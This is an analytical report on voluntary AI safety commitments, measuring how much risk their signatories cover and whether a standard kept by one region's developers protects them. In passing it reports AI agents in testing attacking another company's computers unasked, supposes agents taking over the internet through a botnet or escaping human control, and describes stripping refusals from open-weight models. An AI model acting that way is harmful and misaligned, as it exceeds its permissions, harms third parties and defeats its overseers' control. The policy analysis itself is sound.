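# International coverage of voluntary AI safety commitments, and whether a standard kept by one region's laboratories can protect its signatories

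## Voluntary AI safety commitments and how much they cover

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to follow stated safety practices, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments have collected these promises since 2023, usually at a summit or a White House event, and have published them with the names of the companies that agreed, called signatories.

Most of these promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The worry is that they could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping people build biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. A model consists of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that the developer sets through training. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models,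 whose weights are published so that anyone in any country can download, run and modify them.

A signatory limits only its own conduct. An outside developer, meaning one that can build highly capable models but has not signed, can still build and release a model with the same dangerous abilities, and people in the signatory's country may use it or be harmed by its use. It is therefore unclear how much a regional standard, meaning a commitment kept only by the developers of one country or group of allies, protects the people there. That depends partly on how much of the dangerous activity the signatories carry out, which is hard to tell from a list of names.

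### The Seoul commitments

The widest set of promises about severe risk is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, six months after the first such summit at Bletchley Park. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) archives the full text.

The commitment centers on risk thresholds. A signatory assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets in advance the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose that threshold, and gives specific examples. It then checks how close each model comes to the threshold. It also describes how it will keep the risk below the threshold, such as by changing the model's behavior or securing unreleased weights against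 theft, and what it will do if a model reaches the threshold anyway. If no mitigation is enough, the signatory promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company agreed to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them, though governments and other "trusted actors" may contribute. Two signatories could therefore both keep the promise with very different levels of caution. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach later if they explain the change publicly, so a company could weaken its promise to stop.

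Sixteen companies signed at first, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records. Four more joined by 7 February 2025, just before the French summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The British government's own page for the commitments, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), still showed no later addition in June 2026. Sorted by country, with the help of TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* for the first sixteen, the list looks like this:

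| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The British government described the first sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This was close to true for the United States, where Apple was the most obvious gap, but much less true for China. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all develop large general-purpose models, and none of them is among the twenty signatories. MLex noted that Alibaba and Tencent have both backed Zhipu and MiniMax, which did sign, but investing in a signatory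 does not commit a company to anything about its own models. Companies absent from the Seoul list may still have made promises elsewhere, since Chinese developers have industry commitments of their own.

### Commitments before and after Seoul

The Seoul promises had an American forerunner. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The companies undertook to:

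- test models for dangerous abilities by having people attack and probe them (red-teaming), both in-house and with outsiders
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased weights from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
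- apply frontier AI to problems like climate change and the early detection of cancer

This list contains no threshold and no promise to stop. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than the company's own best existing model. A weak developer's next model is therefore covered even if it is far less capable than the leading models, while a strong developer can release a model just below its own best without it being covered. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Two of the sixteen, Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI, are not American.

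In Europe, signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the legal obligations that the EU's AI Act places on providers of these models are binding. A provider that signs the code can demonstrate compliance by following it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with severe risk, and it is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

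A company can sign only part of the code. xAI signed just the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories in August 2025, but by September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21, plus xAI. The reason for the drop is unclear. Signatories can leave whenever they like, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), but a company might also drop off the list because it merged or closed.

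Frontier AI developers made another set of voluntary commitments at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but these add nothing to the coverage of severe risk. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The Indian IT minister's summary, reported in ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), was that the companies would help policymakers understand how people use AI in practice and would evaluate models across languages and local contexts. TIME observed that the commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

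The newest of the five is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it gains access to computer systems in unintended ways
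2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Unlike the Seoul promise, these four layers do not oblige a company to stop at a given level of risk. The accord is stronger on outside checking, which the Seoul companies had promised to take into account only "as appropriate". However, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, the signatories did not adopt a common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose its own.

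Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text, but that neither company signed. She also noted that the accord had no penalties or timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date.

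### What it means to cover something

People often describe a commitment as "global" or "industry-wide" on the strength of who signed it. A more exact idea is needed to judge whether a regional standard protects anyone. Coverage is the share of the risk-creating activity that signatories carry out. With *n* developers, let *aᵢ* be the amount of that activity by developer *i*, and let *bᵢ* be 1 if the developer has signed and 0 if it has not. Then

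coverage = (*a₁b₁* + *a₂b₂* + … + *aₙbₙ*) / (*a₁* + *a₂* + … + *aₙ*).

A commitment can lose coverage even if nobody withdraws, because developers outside it can grow. Suppose three developers account for 50, 30 and 20 units of activity. If the two largest sign, coverage is 80%. If the third then expands from 20 units to 70, coverage falls to 80 out of 150, or 53%.

The difficulty is in estimating *a*, because nobody publishes a figure for "risk-creating activity" and the right proxy depends on the danger. For the risk that a model will behave dangerously while its developer is still training or testing it, the relevant quantity is something like the amount of training and internal use at the frontier. For misuse by criminals, it is the number of people who can get hold of a capable model whose safeguards are weak or removable. A developer might account for a large share of one of these quantities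 and very little of the other. In practice, people use four simpler measures instead.

Press releases report the **signatory count**. Without a total for comparison, this number cannot show how much of the industry is missing, and it counts a small firm the same as the market leader.

Diplomats reasonably care about the number of countries represented, since a company from a new country may bring its government into the discussion. But a country counts as represented even if only one of its companies signs. China was counted from the first day at Seoul, when Zhipu was its only signatory. When MiniMax and 01.ai joined, the number of Chinese signatories tripled, but the country count stayed at six.

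**Capability share** counts only developers whose best model scores above a chosen capability threshold and measures what fraction of them have signed. This comes closer to measuring coverage, because the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the strongest models. It sets *a* at 1 for every developer above the threshold and 0 for every developer below it. The result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The scores must also come from the same version of one index on the same date, or they won't be comparable.

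**Conduct change** replaces *b*, which records only whether a developer signed, with the fraction of each developer's activity that changed because it signed. A company contributes nothing if it signs and ignores the promise, or if it keeps the promise fully but would have done the same without it.

That last consequence may seem unfair to conscientious companies, and it needs a qualification. People's safety depends on what developers do, whatever the reason. A laboratory that tests whether its models could help someone make bioweapons is doing something useful whether or not a summit prompted it. Conduct change measures what the commitment itself achieved, which matters when deciding whether to put effort into getting more signatures. A promise might also change nothing in the year a company makes it but matter later, when the company wants to skip a safety measure and would find it embarrassing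 to do so publicly.

### How far signatories do what they promised

The best evidence on whether companies kept their voluntary commitments concerns the American commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the eight commitments. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

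The sixteen companies had signed the same commitments, but their scores ranged from 4 to 25 points out of 30, with a mean of 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), Amazon and Meta (66.7% each), IBM (53.3%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50.0% each), Cohere (43.4%), and Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (36.7% each). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The paper also lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored about 50%.

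Results differed just as much from one promise to another. Every company reported what its models can do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores described there fit the lower figure.) This gap matters because someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without the safeguards on its developer's servers.

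These scores are weaker evidence of companies' conduct than they seem. They probably understate what companies do, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good security that it prefers not to describe, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish proof. The scores probably overstate how much companies changed their conduct, because a company that earned a point might have done the same without signing. For example, a developer that wants customers will advertise what its model can do, and Wang and colleagues remark that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities.

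The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off, so the head start was small, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fitted the early signers' existing business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Part of the explanation seems to be that companies already inclined to do what the commitments asked signed first, and they would score well whether or not signing had any effect. A cleaner test would compare each company's practice before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that stayed out. Wang and colleagues did neither, and they recommend that future commitments require a report some months after signature,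 partly so that outsiders can tell what changed.

Four major developers made an earlier, more specific promise at Bletchley in 2023, when they agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided that access. The report described only one point in time, and the delay did not mean that the three had refused. Still, by that account, only one of the four had kept the promise nearly six months after making it, so counting signatories would have overstated compliance.

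### Fourteen developers compared

The table below covers fourteen well-known developers of large general-purpose models and four of the commitments. It leaves out the New Delhi commitments, which do not deal with severe risk. Developers are listed by country, not by capability. The percentages are the scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Developer | Headquarters | Seoul | US 2023 (score) | EU code | White House Accord |
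| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Yes (66.7%) | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes (80.0%) | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Yes | Yes (76.7%) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | Yes | Yes (66.7%) | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes (73.3%) | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | US | Yes, by February 2025 | Yes (50.0%) | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes (83.3%) | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | US | Yes | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
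| Mistral AI | France | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | No | No |
| ByteDance | China | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | China | No | No | No | No |

The Seoul commitments have 20 signatories from six countries. Ten of the fourteen developers covered here (71%) have signed, but the rate differs sharply by country. All eight American companies signed, compared with only one of the five Chinese companies.

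The share of developers that signed the Seoul commitments also depends on which developers are counted. It is 100% if only the six companies of the White House Accord are included, and 60% if the four Chinese developers that did not sign are added. Developers could be chosen by capability ranking, but someone would still have to decide whether to include the top five or the top fifteen. A longer list makes sense if models well below the best already have dangerous abilities. If only the very best models have them, the short list is the right one, at least until other developers catch up.

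The same rows show that the number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage. The EU code has 21 full signatories and the accord has six, but each covers six of these fourteen developers (seven for the EU code if xAI's partial signature counts). Most of the EU code's additional signatories are companies such as Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, whose participation has little bearing on frontier risk. The accord adds outside auditors for six companies, which may deepen what they do, but all six had already signed at Seoul.

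No row in the table has a reliable figure for how much signing changed conduct. The scores come closest, but they concern a different set of promises, cover only seven of the ten Seoul signatories, and stop at the end of 2024. Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory in the table, has no score. This gap matters because anyone hoping to widen the list would want to know whether signing changes conduct outside the American group.

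### Hard cases

The definition of coverage also has to cope with companies that do not sit neatly inside or outside a commitment.

Suppose that a company signs and then stops building frontier models. It still counts as a signatory, and its country still counts as covered even if it has no other signatory, but the company contributes nothing. The Seoul companies restricted their promises to frontier AI, which they defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company with no such model keeps its promises without doing anything. Wang and colleagues found the same effect with the 2023 promise to mark AI-generated sound and images. Fourteen of the sixteen companies scored 100% on it, many of them only because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. Under the activity definition, a company that stops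 building frontier models drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, which seems right because it is neither a success for the commitment nor a gap in it. If its engineers and weights go to a developer that has not signed, coverage falls.

Foreign subsidiaries are harder to classify because the Seoul text has no rule about them, or about who inherits a promise when a company changes hands. It only names organisations and defines "home government" as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. The British government listed "Google / Google DeepMind" as one entry, which includes a London laboratory with an American parent, but not every signatory has such an entry. The sensible test is who controls the decision to train or release a model. If the parent has signed and makes that decision, the subsidiary's work counts as covered wherever its offices are, but the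 subsidiary does not add a new country to the coverage. By the same reasoning, a signatory's minority stake in an independent laboratory abroad does not extend coverage to that laboratory. The listed names can also change. When CNA reported the December meeting on the White House Accord, SpaceX appeared in the list where xAI had been in September. The Seoul text does not settle whether xAI's promise at Seoul now obliges SpaceX.

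The most important case for a regional standard involves an open-weight model. An outside developer publishes the weights, and a firm in a signatory's country downloads them, adapts the model for a use such as customer service or programming, and sells the result at home. The product comes from a country whose developers have signed, but the company that trained the model has made no commitments. Neither have most such sellers, because the commitments apply only to the companies named on them.

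If the seller is a signatory, one could argue that it must assess what it sells, because the Seoul commitments cover deploying "systems" as well as models. But it can no longer assess risks before and during training, since another party has already finished the training. The definition of frontier AI, read literally, also excludes an adapted model that trails the best ones, even if the model is capable enough to do serious harm. The White House Accord similarly refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that far more companies deploy models than train them, and says it remains to be seen whether those deployers will adopt the accord.

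In this case, voluntary commitments don't cover training the model or publishing its weights. They cover adapting and selling it only if the seller has signed and considers the product subject to its commitment. Even then, the seller's safeguards protect only its own customers, and the original weights remain available to everyone else.

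## The argument that a one-region standard fails its signatories

The case of open-weight models suggests a broader argument that regional standards burden signatories with precautions but leave them and their countries exposed to the models of developers that have not signed. The strength of this argument depends on what signatories want protection from and on how different developers' precautions combine.

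### Three kinds of protection

The most obvious danger is physical or economic harm from any developer's model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that the attack injured no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would hurt people in the signatories' countries no matter which developer had built the agents.

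Signatories can also lose business to less careful rivals. Suppose a signatory holds back a model for two months to test whether it could help someone make a pathogen, and a customer who needs a model now buys one from an outside developer. The signatory has lost a sale, even though nobody was harmed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than thirty countries and international organisations, lists this among the reasons companies may invest too little in safety.

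Finally, an accident at one developer could make the public distrust all of them, or lead a government to regulate in haste. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and compares such an event to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. For example, if an outside developer's agents shut down a power grid on another continent, legislators in a signatory's country might ban all AI agents, including those that had passed every test.

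A standard can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Strict testing might stop criminals from misusing the signatories' models but drive away customers. A trusted safety label might attract banks and hospitals as customers but would not stop a criminal from downloading an outside developer's model. Neither would necessarily help after an accident elsewhere, unless legislators could tell careful developers from careless ones.

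### The argument in four premises

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Harm from a model crosses borders.
2. Outside developers have comparable models, or soon will.
3. No equivalent rule binds those developers.
4. The signatories' restraint neither restrains outside developers nor survives their competition.

Therefore, a standard that only one region's developers keep fails to protect them.

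What each premise has to mean depends on the kind of protection. Some kinds do not need every premise:

| Premise | Harm from a model | Loss of business | Distrust or hasty regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Harm crosses borders | An outside model can do serious harm in a signatory's country | Not needed, because customers can buy from abroad even if harm stays local | Not needed, because news of a distant accident may be enough |
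| 2. Comparable models | An outside model is capable enough to be dangerous, even if it trails the best | An outside model is good enough, at its price, for customers to switch | Hardly needed, because a weaker model can still cause a frightening accident |
| 3. No equivalent rule | No rule makes outside developers guard against the same danger | No rule costs outside developers as much | No rule makes such an accident unlikely |
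| 4. Restraint neither spreads nor lasts | Outside developers stay careless and, for complete failure, signatories give up their own precautions too | Customers do not reward caution enough to cover its cost | Outside developers stay careless, and the public blames signatories as well |

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies often deploy AI systems outside the country where they developed them, and that the harm may occur in the country of deployment instead. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) defines cross-border harm broadly, to include any harm whose impacts, scale or causes extend beyond one country, from an injury to one person to a catastrophe. The argument depends only on serious harms that reach a signatory's country. Some harms stay within one country, such as injuries to patients from a faulty medical chatbot that only that country's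 hospitals use.

Countries also differ in how exposed they are. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that many developing countries have weak cyber defences and health systems that could not cope with a sudden rise in patients. If a country has no frontier developer, any voluntary standard that protects it is one signed by foreign laboratories.

Premise 2 is open to dispute because "comparable" could mean close to the best model or capable enough to be dangerous. The technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. Even if he is right, a model well behind the best might still help someone break into a hospital's computers. The words "or soon will" also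 make the premise depend on the lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and appearing in an outside developer's model.

Some policies are meant to keep premise 2 false for longer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, better protect models from theft, and prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce some of its abilities. If these measures worked, a regional standard could protect its signatories for some time even if no outside developer agreed to it.

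The important word in premise 3 is "equivalent". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, as long as it deals with the gaps that cross-border development and use create. If a national law required an outside developer to take similar precautions against the same danger, premise 3 could be false for that developer even if it had signed nothing. A law about political content would not make the premise false, nor would a law that covered only products sold at home if the developer could still publish its weights worldwide.

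*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems. Rost left China out of the comparison because a fair assessment would have required reading regulations in Chinese, so the paper is not evidence that Chinese developers without such commitments are unregulated.

Premise 4 combines two claims. The first is that signatories' caution does not make outside developers more careful. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous ones. Amodei applies the claim to whole countries in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies slowed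 down.

However, Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practice can spread between companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt safety methods that a company publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an insider's account, and his company benefits if it is true. It is also mostly about companies that recruit from the same pool of people. The pressure may be much weaker on a developer that hires in another country and sells to different customers.

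The other claim in premise 4 is that competition wears down the signatories' own restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, saying that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). But stopping development is far more expensive than testing a model before release. A company might keep testing its models for years in a market where it could not afford to pause for six months.

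Competition can also weaken a safety policy without anyone breaking it. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. If an outside developer releases a model that can help with a cyberattack, a signatory's model with the same ability adds less risk. The signatory could then, under its own policy, release a model it would have held back a month earlier.

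Whether restraint gives rivals an opening also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four parameters: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on the values of these parameters, both players pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. Premise 4 fits the last outcome well, but it is only one of the four. According to the article, that outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips.

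### How individual efforts combine

Even if all four premises are true of some outside developer, how much that developer matters depends on the danger. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can combine into something that everyone shares, such as safety. In the notation of Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, *X* is the amount that everyone shares and *xᵢ* is what individual *i* contributes. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with the defence of a city:

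- **Sum of all efforts:** *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*. One wall protects the city, and its strength depends on how much work the builders do in total.
- **Weakest effort:** *X* = min(*x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*). The wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point.
- **Best effort:** *X* = max(*x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*). The city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

Misuse of a freely available model is close to the weakest-effort case. If six developers train their models to refuse to help write malicious software and a seventh publishes weights with safeguards that are easy to remove, a criminal can use the seventh model, provided it is capable enough. Bengio and colleagues add that a developer cannot recall open weights after release, and that people can run them unmonitored. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that one company's strong security gives limited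 protection if competitors deploy systems that bad actors can exploit.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) applies the same reasoning to networks of interacting AI agents. Regulators usually concentrate on the largest companies, but their compliance is not enough when a network's security depends on whoever makes the weakest effort.

Real misuse is probably a little less extreme than Hirshleifer's weakest-effort rule suggests. Cornes (2007) analyses intermediate "weaker link" situations, of which that rule is the limiting case. Many criminals will try the chatbot they already have, and some will give up when it refuses. The signatories' safeguards therefore stop some misuse even if a less careful model is available, but they do little against someone determined to find that model.

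Accidents with autonomous systems usually follow the sum rule. Each developer's agents could go wrong independently of the others', so every developer adds to the total risk. Any developer that takes more care reduces that total, so a signatory's precautions still help when outside developers are careless.

Loss of control of the most capable model can resemble the best-effort case only under certain conditions. If just one model is capable enough to escape human control, only its developer's precautions matter, and the best effort decides the outcome if that developer is also the most careful. The best effort could also decide the outcome if one laboratory found a reliable way to control such models and everyone else adopted it. A regional standard might then provide nearly all the protection available, as long as the leading developer had signed. But the signatories' care would no longer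 be enough if an outside developer took the lead, or if somewhat weaker models could also escape control.

So the argument against a regional standard is strongest where safety depends on the weakest effort, as with open-weight misuse. Even there, economic theory offers some hope, because nobody can free ride by leaving the work to others. Anyone who does less lowers everyone's safety, including their own. The temptation to free ride arises where safety depends on the total effort or the best effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments and found the least free riding under the weakest-effort rule and the most under the best-effort rule.

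An outside developer may have less reason to cooperate than the people in those experiments, because it might earn money from the model and suffer little of the harm. Varian shows that when safety depends on the weakest effort, each participant matches the other's effort only up to the level it would choose for itself. Safety cannot rise above the level chosen by the participant that gains least from it relative to its cost, so a signatory gains no extra safety by going further. If participants' costs differ, adding participants tends to make the system less reliable, because a newcomer may find safety especially expensive. Each new developer that can build a dangerous open-weight model adds to this problem.

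### Partial protection

The sum case is easier to judge with numbers. The following figures are an illustration, not estimates for real companies. Suppose that five signatories each have a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, and two outside developers each have a 4% chance. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.96²) = 16.7%.

The table shows what happens if developers halve their own risk. The figures for ten years assume that nothing else changes.

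| Who halves their risk | Chance of an incident in one year | Chance in ten years | Expected incidents in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 16.7% | 84% | 1.8 |
| The five signatories | 12.4% | 73% | 1.3 |
| All seven developers | 8.7% | 60% | 0.9 |

The regional standard achieves a little over half of the yearly reduction in risk that a universal one would. This is close to the signatories' share of the risk before anyone acts, which is 10 of the 18 percentage points of individual risk, or 56%. Even if the signatories eliminated their own risk entirely, the two outside developers would still leave a 7.8% chance of an incident each year.

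Whether the standard "fails to protect" its signatories depends on what that phrase means. Critics of regional standards can say it fails because the chance of a serious incident within ten years is still 73%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* uses this reading when it doubts that voluntary frameworks will provide "adequate protection". Defenders can say a standard fails only if it makes no difference, and this one prevents about one incident every twenty years. Amodei relies on this second reading when he proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards without necessarily waiting for a global agreement. Both sides can accept every number in the table. The first reading is more natural if a single incident would be a catastrophe, and the second if the world could recover from each one.

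The example makes two assumptions that may be wrong. One is that incidents are independent. Bengio and colleagues point out that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, so several could fail together. The other is that the outside developers' risk stays at 4% whatever the signatories do. Restraint could cause leakage, where risky activity, customers or investment shift to developers who are not bound. If leakage raised each outside developer's risk from 4% to about 6.4%, the total would return to 16.7%, cancelling the standard's benefit. Premise 4 therefore holds only if the outside developers' risk rises substantially or the signatories' own precautions collapse. Otherwise, the standard still provides partial protection.

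### The costs of wider coordination

The gap between 12.4% and 8.7% is the case for bringing in the other two developers. Bengio and colleagues identify four problems that are harder for countries to solve without strong international coordination:

- one country's AI activity can impose costs on people in another
- companies can move to places with looser rules (regulatory arbitrage)
- some governments are much less able than others to oversee AI
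- incompatible national standards can divide markets or make safety measures less effective

But Bengio and colleagues say that coordination has drawbacks. It limits national sovereignty and leaves countries less room to try different rules or adapt them to their own culture, economy and institutions. Negotiations between governments with different priorities can also be slow. They make no policy recommendations and leave open where international coordination is necessary and what form it should take.

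A wider agreement might also have to be weaker to get everyone to join. Suppose all seven developers in the example sign, but only because the precautions are milder and cut each one's risk by a quarter instead of half. The chance of an incident is then 12.8% a year, slightly higher than the 12.4% under the stricter regional standard. For misuse of open-weight models, the weaker agreement could still be better, because even a small improvement by the least careful developer may protect people more than a large improvement by the others.

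## How models released elsewhere reach the signatories' countries

Harm from a model can cross a border by five routes. People can pay to use a foreign model over the internet, download its weights, or use a local product built on it. Someone can steal weights the developer meant to keep private. An autonomous system can act on computers abroad without anyone there choosing to use it. How much a government, a court or the developer can do about the harm depends heavily on the route.

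### Paid access and downloadable weights

A developer that sells access to a model can monitor customers' requests, refuse some of them, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations for defensive work, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A government that objects to a foreign service can order internet providers to block it and banks to refuse payments, though some users will get around the block. Its courts can do little to a developer with no staff or property in the country.

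A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control, since it cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. Users can also remove the model's built-in refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of doing so for one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Border controls can do almost nothing to stop a file that anyone can download, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one practical limit on who can run a large model. The weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is too much for an ordinary computer, so most users have to rent access from a hosting company. Seven providers were already selling access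 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day the weights came out.

A court can order a host in its own country to stop serving a model, and a host can watch for misuse much as a developer would. Neither can stop an attacker who owns suitable servers, rents them in a country that does not cooperate, or uses a model small enough to run without a host.

### Local products built on foreign models

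People can also use a foreign model without knowing it. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Two US House committees then began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. In a later letter to the delivery company DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees' chairmen accepted that firms may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise.

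The committees' final report, in November 2026, concluded that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. A firm can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product. The chairmen compared this with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress later spent $5 billion removing from American networks. Equipment such as a radio on a phone mast is easier to find than a model inside another product.

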